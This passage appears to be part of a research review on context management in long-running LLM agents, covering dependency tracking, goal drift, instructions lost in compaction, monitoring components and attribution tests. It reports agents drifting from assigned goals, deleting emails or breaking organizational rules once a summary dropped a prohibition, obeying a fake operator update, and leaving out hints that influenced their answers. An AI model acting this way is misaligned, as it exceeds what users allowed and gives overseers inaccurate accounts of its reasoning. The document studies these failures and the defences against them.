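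In the researchers' test of 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, compared with 11 when they stopped changes from spreading along the links. That difference could be due to chance. The benchmark also supplied the links, so it tests only whether a program can follow them, not whether it can find them. *STALE (2026)*, a benchmark of 400 conflicts between old and new memories, suggests that models need help with such chains, because conflicts in which one change affects other memories were especially hard for them.

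### Missing links, spurious links and the cost of writing them

Tether's result of 0.3% depends on finding nearly all the relations. In that experiment, the user stated the relations in the same message that asked for the check, and the memory writer recorded 99.8% of them. Wang, Wu and colleagues also tested putting the relations in a separate session. The assistant published 9.4% of affected objects when the relations came before the check and 22.1% when they came after it. A memory of separate facts did far worse in both cases, at about 60%. A-Mem and Graphiti did better than Tether, at 2% to 3%, because the assistant checked almost everything when it used them.

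The writer missed links because it sees only part of the store, which is also why the assistant misses outdated verdicts. When the relations came before the check, the writer recorded all 274 links whose relation it could see and none of the 52 whose relation it couldn't. When the relations came after the check, the writer had to add links to a verdict it had already stored. It often didn't, even with the verdict in view, perhaps because its instructions were to update a record only when that record's standing changed.

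Longer chains are more likely to have a missing link. If each link independently has a 10% chance of being missing, a chain of three links has a 27% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.9³). In the separate-session test, the assistant published 1 of the 370 affected objects with a complete chain and 40 of the 81 with a missing link.

A complete chain of dependencies is no use if the model writing the memory never records the failure. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote the memory and acted on it, Tether published 30% of affected objects, and about half of these cases came from unrecorded failures. In a replay of 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language, gpt-6-luna usually failed to mark the affected versions when the user mentioned an advisory only in passing. Tether still published none of the objects that depended on those versions, but only because it checks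 again when a newer version is on record. Without that rule, it published 54%.

In Tether, spurious links lead to unnecessary checks. Adding one false link for every five real ones doubled the number of checks per unaffected object from 0.15 to 0.30. The rule about newer versions causes similar waste, withdrawing 9.6% of the passes that were still good. In a system like ContextWeaver, a spurious link would fill one of only three places, displacing an observation the agent might need.

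*TRACE* (2026) describes a two-stage way to limit false links. The first stage proposes many pairs in which a new observation might undermine an old statement. The second uses the original text to check whether the old statement could still be true. A new observation doesn't cancel an old statement just because they share a topic.

Writing links also uses computation. ContextWeaver's summaries added $0.35 to $0.52 per task, and the agent has to wait for a summary at every step. Tether's writer used 21% more tokens than one that stored separate facts, though following the links took well under a millisecond. In the setup tested, Tether uses fewer tokens overall than checking everything once a check takes more than about 5,400 tokens. An agent should probably just repeat a quick signature check, but it could save a lot by not repeating a laboratory test. Wang, Wu and colleagues add that the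 agent should still verify everything if the links are incomplete and a single bad publication would be unacceptable.

### What a step used and what the goal needs

A complete dependency graph can still lead an agent to keep the wrong information. ContextWeaver starts from the current step, so if the agent has started repairing an unrelated test, ContextWeaver will collect whatever helps with that test. Classical backward tracing starts from the goal and would leave the test out unless the goal required it.

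A goal can also require something that no step has used. If the workshop agent hasn't yet checked any room for step-free access, none of its steps depends on that requirement, so following links from past steps won't find it. Reuse scores have the same gap, as the case of Nancy's email address shows.

*ASCon* (2026), which traces failures in teams of agents, uses a model to record two kinds of dependency between steps. A step has a content dependency if it uses an earlier step's output, and a goal or context dependency if the earlier step set its task or a constraint it must follow. Matching text is much better suited to finding content dependencies, because a step can respect a $3,000 budget without mentioning the figure.

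In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, Wang, Pneg and Wang (2026) tie evidence to the goal. When the agent calls a tool, it states exactly which words of the user's instructions the call serves, and the program links the result to the same words. If the connection is unclear, the program leaves the result unassigned instead of guessing from similar wording. Before each action, the program groups the relevant evidence under the requirements it serves. The links don't establish that a requirement has been met, so the agent still needs a test for that.

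Across three benchmarks, this method raised GPT-5.6-luna's average success rate from 44.5% to 50.2%. Most of the gain came from the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, where the rate rose from 62.4% to 73.5%. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, the average rose only from 43.8% to 45.9%, and the BrowseComp-Plus rate fell from 68.2% to 62.7%. The method also changes how the agent stores and retrieves evidence, so these scores don't show how much the links to requirements contributed.

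An agent can store both kinds of link, because they have different uses. If the workshop's venue bans outside caterers, the agent can follow the dependency links from the old rule to the lunch order and reconsider the order. If the organizer decides to skip lunch, the agent can use the goal tree to find the observations it was keeping for lunch. It should check the dependency links before dropping any of them, since the order for the coffee break may depend on the same catering rule.

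## How relevance judgements fail over long tasks

An agent can judge relevance worse at step 300 than at step 3, even if it has a goal tree, a good way of choosing observations and a record of dependencies. Its understanding of the goal may have shifted, or it may no longer have the text it needs to judge well. These failures are hard to notice because the agent usually keeps doing competent work, even if that work no longer serves the goal.

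### When the goal shifts

Goal drift occurs when an agent departs from its assigned goal over the course of a task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. The agent managed the fund's portfolio with a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in it. Each simulated quarter, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell stocks. No stock was both low-emission and high-profit, so no purchase served both aims.

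The researchers then pressured the agent with news about more profitable competitors and emails from stakeholders who wanted better returns, but nobody told it to change its goal. The drift score compares how the agent invested with and without this pressure. If it put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted. Their drift scores were 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A stronger prompt, which described the assigned goal as the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other aim, almost eliminated the drift.

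The agents found it harder to return to their original goal after pursuing a subgoal. In another version, the goal was low emissions, but the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then notice that this subgoal was complete and switch back. Even with the stronger prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. It always bought the right stocks, though in the hardest runs it didn't sell all of the old ones.

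The growing distance from the goal, which appears only at the start of the context, can't by itself be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in nearly every case.

Arike and colleagues favor another explanation, pattern-matching. After an agent has pursued profit for many steps, its context is full of examples of it doing so, and a language model tends to continue the patterns in its context. When the researchers replaced the agent's past turns with random strings, drift scores rose with the number of such turns. But an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, which automatically gives it the highest possible drift score. The test therefore shows that the agent tends to imitate its past turns, not that it adopted a different goal. The researchers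 call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, using profit as the goal and a more explicit prompt. Under pressure for 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or close to zero drift. The researchers then had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Each model ran for ten steps, with the correct goal in its prompt and GPT-4o mini's 30 steps in its context.

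| Model | Under pressure from the start | After taking over from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | almost no drift | returned to the goal |
| GPT-5-mini | almost no drift | returned to the goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | almost no drift | usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | almost no drift | usually identified the goal but struggled to pursue it |
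| Gemini 2.5 Flash | almost no drift | continued the drift |
| Qwen3-235B | almost no drift | continued the drift |

In a longer test, GPT-4o mini first spent 32 steps pursuing a subgoal of low emissions, then ten more when it should have been pursuing profit. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but they kept the low-emission stocks from the earlier subgoal.

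This is good evidence that an agent that does well in a fresh run won't necessarily behave the same way when it takes over partway through another agent's run. It is weaker evidence of how often agents inherit drift in practice. The takeover test under pressure used a single run of GPT-4o mini, and the agent only had to choose between two aims. In a second simulation, where the agent decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue, every model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered from the same kind of takeover. The newest model tested, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025.

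### How a subgoal takes the goal's place

Arike and colleagues built the fund's profit phase to look for early signs of intrinsification, in which an AI system comes to treat a subgoal as a permanent goal. Pattern-matching is one way this could happen. After 40 steps of raising profits, the agent's context contains a sentence or two about emissions and 40 examples of treating profit as the aim. Compaction can have the same effect more abruptly, because if the summary covers only recent work, profit may be the only aim in it.

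The agent then judges the relevance of all later information against the wrong goal. If it has adopted profit as its goal, it treats share prices as relevant but not emissions figures. It stops looking up emissions, and at the next compaction it has no reason to keep the figures it already has, although they could have revealed the mistake. It also has no reason to check whether the fund has reached the size at which it was supposed to switch back.

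Each of these judgements makes sense given the mistaken goal, so someone looking at a single step may see nothing wrong. The signs appear over many steps, such as when the agent stops making one kind of tool call or continues with a subgoal after meeting its test for completion. Asking the agent to state its goal is a partial check. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of their runs, and models with high drift scores stated the wrong goal more often. But a correct answer doesn't prove correct behavior, as seen in the models that took over from GPT-4o mini.

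The simplest remedy is to restate the goal more explicitly. Menon and colleagues compared prompts with and without a requirement to use the entire budget, including money already in stocks. With the requirement, GPT-5-mini fully recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but most other models improved little or not at all. In another test, they replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

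Restating the goal seems to help most when the agent was unsure what the goal meant. It helps less when the context is full of contrary examples. An agent that takes over a task might do better with the goal, the current state and a list of verified facts than with the full transcript. Menon and colleagues didn't test this, but leaving out the transcript would remove the examples the agent might imitate.

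### Information deleted before its use is known

An agent with a perfectly stable goal can still lose the facts it needs. Suppose a fact has a 98% chance of surviving each compaction. If the compactions are independent and nothing can restore a deleted fact, its chance of surviving 50 of them is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

For a 90% chance of surviving all 50, the fact would need about a 99.8% chance each time.

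Fifty compactions is a lot, but some agents come fairly close. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models on long research and programming tasks. When they triggered compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents usually compact well before the context is full to avoid context rot.

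The calculation gives every fact the same chance of surviving, which is unrealistic. If half the facts always survive and the other half have a 96% chance of surviving each compaction, the first compaction still keeps 98% on average. After 50 compactions, about 56% remain, including all of the first half and 13% of the second. The average loss can therefore be smaller than the formula gives, but it is concentrated in facts the summarizer tends to undervalue, which are likely to include those whose use isn't apparent yet.

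The timing of compaction matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticizes compaction at fixed intervals because it often interrupts an active subgoal and erases information the model still needs. Waiting until the subgoal is complete avoids that problem, but it can still erase facts needed only for a later subgoal.

Repeated work is the most visible sign that an agent has lost information. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests compaction by taking successful runs, compacting the context partway through and having the agent continue. Agents that lost information or progress often repeated work until they ran out of budget.

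A searchable archive makes the loss reversible. If the agent has a probability r of looking for a missing fact and finding it, its chance of having the fact when needed rises from 0.36 to

0.36 + 0.64r

That gives 0.87 if r is 0.8, but only 0.49 if r is 0.2. The archive also holds the original text, so an error in one summary doesn't have to carry over into the next.

However, an agent with an archive may not use it well. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and included the file's location in the summary. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as before, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The test covered only three papers, with two runs each.

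One possible reason is that the agents had little to recover, because their code and results were already on disk. That would also explain why Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did equally well whether they compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Another possible reason is that an agent often can't tell that it has forgotten something, so it doesn't search. A summary could reduce this problem by listing what the archive contains. CarryOn avoids it by ranking the stored evidence before every action, whether or not the agent searches.

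### Standing instructions that no subgoal mentions

Files on disk preserve what the agent has made, but usually not what the user told it to avoid. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such instructions side constraints. A side constraint, such as "Do not delete any emails until I confirm", changes which actions are acceptable without changing the goal. The user states it outright, unlike the unstated conditions that connect one subgoal to another. But it isn't a step toward the goal, so a summary of objectives, progress and next steps has no obvious place for it.

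The deletion of Summer Yue's emails is the best-known case, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue herself.

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause such deletions. They asked an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. After about 100,000 tokens, the program compacted the context and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it deleted some afterwards in 30.

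The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have happened because the summaries could still describe the task wrongly.

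Estimates of how often constraints disappear vary widely. When Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long conversations and then compacted the conversations, 17% of the constraints survived on average. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions and found that 81% survived the next summary. The first test was harsher, with a single constraint at the start of a context that was usually 100,000 tokens long, and it mostly used open models to write the summaries. In one of its datasets, about 90% of constraints survived when the context was only 10,000 tokens long.

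The real sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary use, but the 81% average combines very different results for different kinds of instruction. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summarizing model keeps the information needed to continue the task. It can continue without a prohibition, but it needs the prohibition to do the task correctly.

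The losses also build up over successive summaries. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild an existing program under three rules, which forbid copying the original, using the internet and submitting work that isn't their own. The rules appear once, in the first message. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though the prompt for summaries asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

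These losses were slower than the simple formula predicts. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules, and about 36% were left after ten summaries. If each later summary had kept 69% of the remainder, only 3% would have been left. Rules that survived the first summary seem to have had a good chance of surviving the next, partly because some models kept most of the rules every time.

Benchmark scores usually measure only the finished work, so a lost constraint may go unnoticed until the agent violates it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested for violations directly. Each session began with a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After a single compaction of the history into a summary, they broke the rule in 30% of sessions. A further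 check covered five of the models and added sessions containing text meant to make the summary omit the rule. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

Compaction most increased violations of rules specific to an organization, which rose by 50 percentage points. Violations involving dangerous actions, such as disclosing a customer's private data, rose by only 6 points, and models often refuse those actions anyway. The model that wrote the summary also seemed to matter more than the model that worked from it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's, though each figure comes from only 15 sessions.

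The best-supported remedy is to keep standing instructions out of the summary. Chen stores them separately, copies them word for word into the context after every compaction and checks that they are still there. This brought violations back to 0% and added only about 47 tokens. It also didn't make the agents too cautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the instructions were part of the history.

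Someone still has to identify the instructions. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that collects constraints and adds them after the summary. It kept over 90% of them in all three kinds of conversation they tested. Asking the summarizer to preserve constraints was much less effective and kept fewer than 40% of them in ordinary chats.

Protecting instructions has limits, since a program can only copy a rule that someone can state in words. The user may also lift a rule later, so the agent has to recognize a genuine change. When a message in the conversation falsely claimed to be an update from the operator, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a label that said the conversation couldn't override the rules only reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine updates need to arrive through a trusted channel outside the text the model reads.

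### Long chains of justification

An agent can also keep all its instructions and facts and still draw a conclusion from too many uncertain steps. Suppose the workshop agent concludes that it has $800 left for lunch, so it ignores any caterer that charges more than $20 a head. That conclusion depends on five beliefs: the room's listed price is current, it covers the whole day, it includes cleaning, the organizer's budget includes tax and nothing else has used any of the money. If each has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is

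0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The agent would therefore be discarding caterers on the basis of a chain that has about a 41% chance of containing an error.

Without the assumption of independence, the probability that all five beliefs are right could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. It would be 0.9 if the beliefs were always right or wrong together, and 0.5 if no two were ever wrong at once. An error in the chain doesn't necessarily make the conclusion false, since two mistakes can cancel out. But the agent has much less reason to trust the whole chain than any one belief in it.

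The weakness is easy to miss because the agent judges the beliefs one at a time, and each looks fairly safe. Compaction can then reduce the reasoning to "lunch budget: $800", with nothing to show how uncertain it was. Wan, Ling and colleagues (2025) note in *COMPASS* that an ambiguous search result or a faulty tool call can grow in this way from a recoverable mistake into a systematic failure. An exact figure or firm conclusion with no source or conditions attached is a warning sign. Tracking changes won't necessarily reveal the problem, because the conclusion may have been wrong from the start rather than gone out of date.

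Confirming one of the five beliefs raises the chance that they are all right only to 66%. Finding a shorter route to the conclusion, such as asking the organizer how much the agent can spend on lunch, is better. A second line of reasoning also helps if it uses different evidence. If two independent chains each have a 59% chance of being sound, the chance that both contain an error is about 17%. If both start from the same web page, the second adds little.

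### Surprises that look off-task

The traveller to Rome who dismissed the remark about John's car missed only an opportunity, but an agent can also dismiss a fact that threatens its whole plan. Suppose the workshop agent is looking for caterers and a search result mentions a rail strike on June 12. A filter that keeps only information about caterers would discard the news of the strike, and the agent could then complete every subgoal even though many guests can't reach the workshop.

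A common sign of this failure is persistence, with the agent retrying an approach that can't succeed. Wan and colleagues designed COMPASS partly to deal with this. It divides the work among three components:

- The Main Agent searches, reads and uses tools.
- The Meta-Thinker monitors its steps and intervenes if it detects a loop, a misused tool or signs that the task is finished. It can call for a new plan, a check or an end to the task.
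- The Context Manager then writes a new brief for the Main Agent, based on earlier notes, the recent steps and the Meta-Thinker's decision.

They tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,266 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. A language model also scored how well each system changed its approach when needed and persisted with a valid plan.

| System | Correct answers | Changing a failed approach | Persisting with a valid plan | Tokens |
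|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full COMPASS | 35.4% | 0.48 | 0.85 | 185,000 |
| Without the Meta-Thinker | 15.2% | 0.12 | 0.92 | 85,000 |
| Without the Context Manager | 26.4% | 0.18 | 0.91 | 156,000 |

Removing the monitor more than halved the success rate, but this probably overstates what monitoring adds. The Context Manager writes its new brief after the monitor intervenes, so removing the monitor may also disable much of the Context Manager. The system without a monitor also used less than half as many tokens as the full system. COMPASS scored about four to six percentage points higher than the strongest multi-agent alternative (31.8%) and a single agent with its own tools for reviewing its reasoning and managing its context (29.8%).

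The monitor has to be capable as well as separate. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor, the system scored 28.5%, lower than the single agent with extra tools. Even the full system scored only 0.48 for changing a failed approach, so it often persisted when it should have stopped.

These results show whether an agent notices that its approach has failed, so they are only indirect evidence of whether it would notice an unexpected fact in time. If a filter deletes the strike notice before the monitor reads it, the monitor can't react to it. In COMPASS, the Context Manager chooses what information both the agent and the monitor receive, so an omission there can affect both.

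A monitor would need to see some of the unfiltered observations to catch surprises. The filter could also check whether each observation reveals something that might make the workshop fail, as well as whether it helps find a caterer. This would take more computation and let through some false alarms, but the agent could limit this check to observations about the date, the place or the people involved.

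### Checking against the original request

Another remedy is for the agent or a separate model to compare the current subgoal and recent actions with the user's exact words at set points. Those words have to come from storage outside the working context, because the latest summary may have drifted from the original request as much as the plan has.

The best time to check depends on the type of failure. A check right after each compaction can catch dropped instructions; Salle and colleagues found that almost a third of the rules were missing after the first compaction. A check at the end of each subgoal can catch an agent that is about to keep working on it unnecessarily. Checks at regular intervals suit gradual drift, but if they happen every 20 steps, the agent will on average be off course for about ten steps before a check catches it. That delay may be acceptable for research, but the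 agent should always check before deleting files or sending money.

The evidence is weaker for scheduled checks than for protected instructions. Chen's method includes a check after each compaction, but the experiments don't separate the check's effect from the effect of copying the rules back in. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that a check shouldn't rely on asking the agent whether it is still pursuing its goal, since several models identified the right goal while holding the wrong stocks. Calculating how much of the portfolio is in stocks that serve the goal would be more reliable.

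## Testing whether an agent picked the right information

The final result alone doesn't show whether an agent picked the right information, because the agent can complete a task despite keeping the wrong information, or keep the right information and fail because of a later mistake. The most direct test is to remove one item from the working context, run the agent again and see whether it does worse.

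### Removing one item

Suppose the workshop agent is about to order lunch, and its context includes a page saying that the venue bans outside caterers. The tester saves the state of the task and runs the agent from that point 40 times with the page and 40 times without it. A run succeeds if the order is one the venue would accept and meets the organizer's other requirements.

With the page, 30 of the 40 runs succeed (75%). Without it, 18 do (45%). The difference is 30 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

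√(0.75 × 0.25 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points. Going two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 10 to 50 points. That is good evidence that the page helps but poor evidence of how much. Halving the standard error would take four times as many runs.

The result also applies only to this lunch order. To learn whether catering rules matter in general, the tester needs many different tasks. Runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, so with eight tasks and five runs of each, it is safer to calculate the difference for each task and work out the standard error from those eight differences.

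Removing the page also shortens the context and may leave a tool call without a result, either of which could change the agent's behavior. As a control, the tester can replace the page with irrelevant text of equal length. If the success rate stays near 45%, the agent needed the page's content. If it returns to about 75%, the shorter context or the missing tool result caused the drop.

The replacement should look like normal tool output, such as the venue's parking directions, because odd text can itself cause failures, as random strings did in Arike and colleagues' experiments. A stricter control is a fact that has the same form as a relevant one but doesn't change the best plan, like the twins in Ask2Decide.

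### When two items carry the same fact

If the venue's confirmation email repeats the catering ban, removing the page may make no difference. The tester could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't need to know about the ban.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with questions about long documents, using facts that appeared in more than one place, such as a chart and the sentence describing it. When they masked only the location listed in the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still correctly answered 93.8% of the questions it had answered correctly before. When they masked every known copy, it correctly answered 53.1%. The three other models scored between 76% and 86% with only the listed location masked, and between 20% and 31% with every known copy masked. The samples are small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, but the drop is large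 for all four. With every known copy masked, the models probably still got some answers right because they could guess them or because the annotators had missed a copy.

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that a tester could easily confuse: whether the agent needs a particular location, whether it depends on the fact stored there, and which copy of the fact it read. Masking one location answers the first question and masking every copy answers the second, but neither test answers the third. The first question is the right one for deciding whether to delete a page, as long as the other copy stays. The second is the right one for judging whether the agent should have looked up the catering rules at all.

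Some copies are in the agent's own writing. If its progress note already says "no outside caterers", deleting the page leaves the fact in view. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), a study of how to make agents forget information, avoids this by rerunning the episode without the item, so that the item never gets into a summary, an answer or a plan. Deleting traces afterwards is harder. In *MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a model chose ten extra conversation turns to delete after the original disclosure of a secret. A reader model given the surviving records that traced back to the secret could still recover it in 39% to 76% of cases.

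Some facts may also be useful only together. The table shows how items A and B would affect the success rate if they were copies of each other, and how they would affect it if the agent needed both.

| | A and B are copies | The agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 75% | 75% |
| Only A removed, or only B | 75% | 45% |
| Both removed | 45% | 45% |
| Worth of A by single removal | 0 points | 30 points |
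| Shapley value of A | 15 points | 15 points |

Removing one item at a time gives the copies no credit, and it counts the same 30 points twice when the agent needs both items. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by adding the items in every possible order and averaging how much each one contributes, so the credit always adds up to 30. But A gets 15 points in both cases, so the tester can't tell from its Shapley value whether deleting A alone would lose no points or all 30. To find out, the tester has to remove A, B and the pair separately.

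*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for retrieved documents, but notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of them.

### The cost of removal, and removing items in groups

Even if the tester removes only one item at a time, testing 50 items at 40 runs each takes 2,000 runs, plus 40 with nothing removed. This method also produces false alarms, because even if none of the 50 items mattered, two or three would differ from the baseline by more than two standard errors. That is a serious problem when most items have no effect, as in Guo and colleagues' tests, so the tester should repeat any striking result with fresh runs.

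Removing items in groups takes fewer runs than removing them one at a time. At 40 runs each, ten groups of five take 400 runs. If two groups turn out to matter, testing their ten members separately takes another 400, for a total of 800. Removing groups can also reveal that information matters when more than one item contains it, but only if those items are in the same group. If the page is in one group and the email in another, the agent can still see the ban when either group is removed.

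The tester can search the context for the key value and have a model check whether each match states the same fact. When Yuan and colleagues masked the copies that a program had found, they got 78% of the additional effect of masking all the annotated copies. Masking every match without checking was at least as effective at removing the fact, but it covered three times the area, so it could also have removed other information the model needed.

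### Estimating influence more cheaply

Context attribution estimates how much each part of a model's input influenced a particular output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a widely used method. They don't run the task again. They take the response the model has already written and calculate how likely the model would be to write it if parts of the context were missing:

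1. Randomly keep or remove each sentence in the context, and calculate the probability p of the original response.
2. Repeat this a few dozen times with different random choices.
3. Fit a simple formula that predicts the probability from which sentences were present.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is a constant. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. A weight of 2 means that including the sentence multiplies the odds of the response by about 7.4. The fitting method, called Lasso, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

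Like the Shapley value, the formula can't distinguish two copies of a fact from two facts that the model needs together. It only adds weights, so it splits the credit equally in both cases.

A high score also doesn't mean that a sentence was useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. If the agent misreads the catering page and orders from a banned caterer, the page gets a high score because it caused the order. The tester still has to measure success to find out whether the information helped with the goal.

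Later methods are designed to measure the influence of each part of the context with less computation. ContextCite has to fit a new formula for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids this by training a method to estimate influence from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses a smaller model in place of the one under study, but the smaller the substitute, the less closely its scores match the original model's.

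*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted attribution to agents. The researchers reveal the trajectory one step at a time and record how much each step raises the probability of the action the agent eventually took. They then remove sentences from the highest-scoring steps. In one case, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest-scoring step was a message in which the user said that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had paid for itself. The method gave plausible answers like this one, but the researchers constructed only eight cases. Revealing steps in order also tends to give the first copy of a fact all the credit, because a second copy adds little to the probability.

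*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, using 1,351 trajectories in which annotators marked the main cause of one action or refusal. Removing one step at a time ranked the marked cause first in 53.7% of cases, and revealing the steps in order did so in 36.9%. Both methods did worse when the cause was further back in the trajectory.

| Behavior to explain | Removal, cause just before | Removal, cause further back | Revealing in order, cause further back |
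|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task action | 100% | 12.0% | 46.9% |
| Unsafe action | 85.2% | 36.8% | 30.1% |
| Refusal | 94.6% | 44.6% | 12.7% |

The 100% score means little, because those trajectories had only two steps to choose from. The low scores in the other columns are more worrying for anyone testing a long task, since even the longest of these trajectories had only 97 steps. But language models helped write the annotations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some actions have more than one reasonable explanation, so a disagreement with the annotations is not always the method's error.

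One action can have several causes because it involves several decisions. When an agent cancels a flight, a policy may explain why it cancelled, while a message from the user explains which reservation it chose. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026), the auditor therefore asks a specific question about the action. A small open model compares the actual action with an alternative that lacks the part the auditor asked about, and the method measures how sensitive this comparison is to each token in the history. It then gives more weight to tokens related to the auditor's question.

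This method takes two forward passes through the small model and one backward pass, compared with 64 forward passes for ContextCite and about 41 for removing each step. Three small models together, with another model settling disagreements, found the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the large models that read the whole trajectory. Liu and colleagues warn that their traces describe evidence in the visible history and don't establish what happened inside the agent's model. Because the method gets more than a third of the sources wrong, it is better for choosing which items to remove first than for replacing the removal test.

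### Labels from later use

Another easy check is whether the agent used an item later. Li and colleagues trained CarryOn's selector on such labels, taken from successful runs on training tasks. These labels can be misleading even when the program traces every use correctly.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs when it uses an old price list, and in 90 of 100 runs of the same tasks when it looks up current prices instead. Labels taken only from successful runs would mark the old list as useful 60 times and never show it causing a failure. A selector trained on those labels could learn to keep the list, even though using it lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points.

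Successful runs also contain fewer situations where the agent had to recover from a mistake. Memories helped most in such situations in Guo and colleagues' tests, so the labels may miss the information that matters most. The labels also mark an unused warning as irrelevant, even if it would have prevented a failure in a slightly different run.

Including failed runs helps, but simply comparing them with successful runs can still mislead. An agent may open a troubleshooting guide only when a task is already going badly, so the guide would appear in many failed runs and look harmful. Running the agent in the same situations with and without the guide avoids this problem.

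An agent may retrieve information without using it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tests for this by altering the past experience that an agent retrieves and checking whether its behavior changes. Across ten models and four systems that learn from experience, the agents didn't always use what they retrieved.

### Whether to believe the agent's own account

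Asking the agent why it kept something is easier than any of these tests. *TRACE* (a method for finding the causes of agents' mistakes, not the system for limiting false links) relies on the agent's stated reasoning, which it searches for phrases such as "According to the KB" (knowledge base) to find which sources shaped a decision. This needs only one model call and costs a sixteenth as much as tracing each source separately, but the results can only be as accurate as the agent's stated reasoning.

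To test whether a model's stated reasoning includes the information that influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model mentions it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often didn't mention the hint, with mention rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint.

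Many models write out their thinking before they answer, and researchers find far more mentions of a hint there than in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* tested open models and found that 87.5% of the thinking mentioned the hint but only 28.6% of the answers did. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 93.0% and 0.0% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Both studies searched for keywords, so these figures are rough, but the search method alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A tester who can read the thinking should use it instead of the explanation in the answer.

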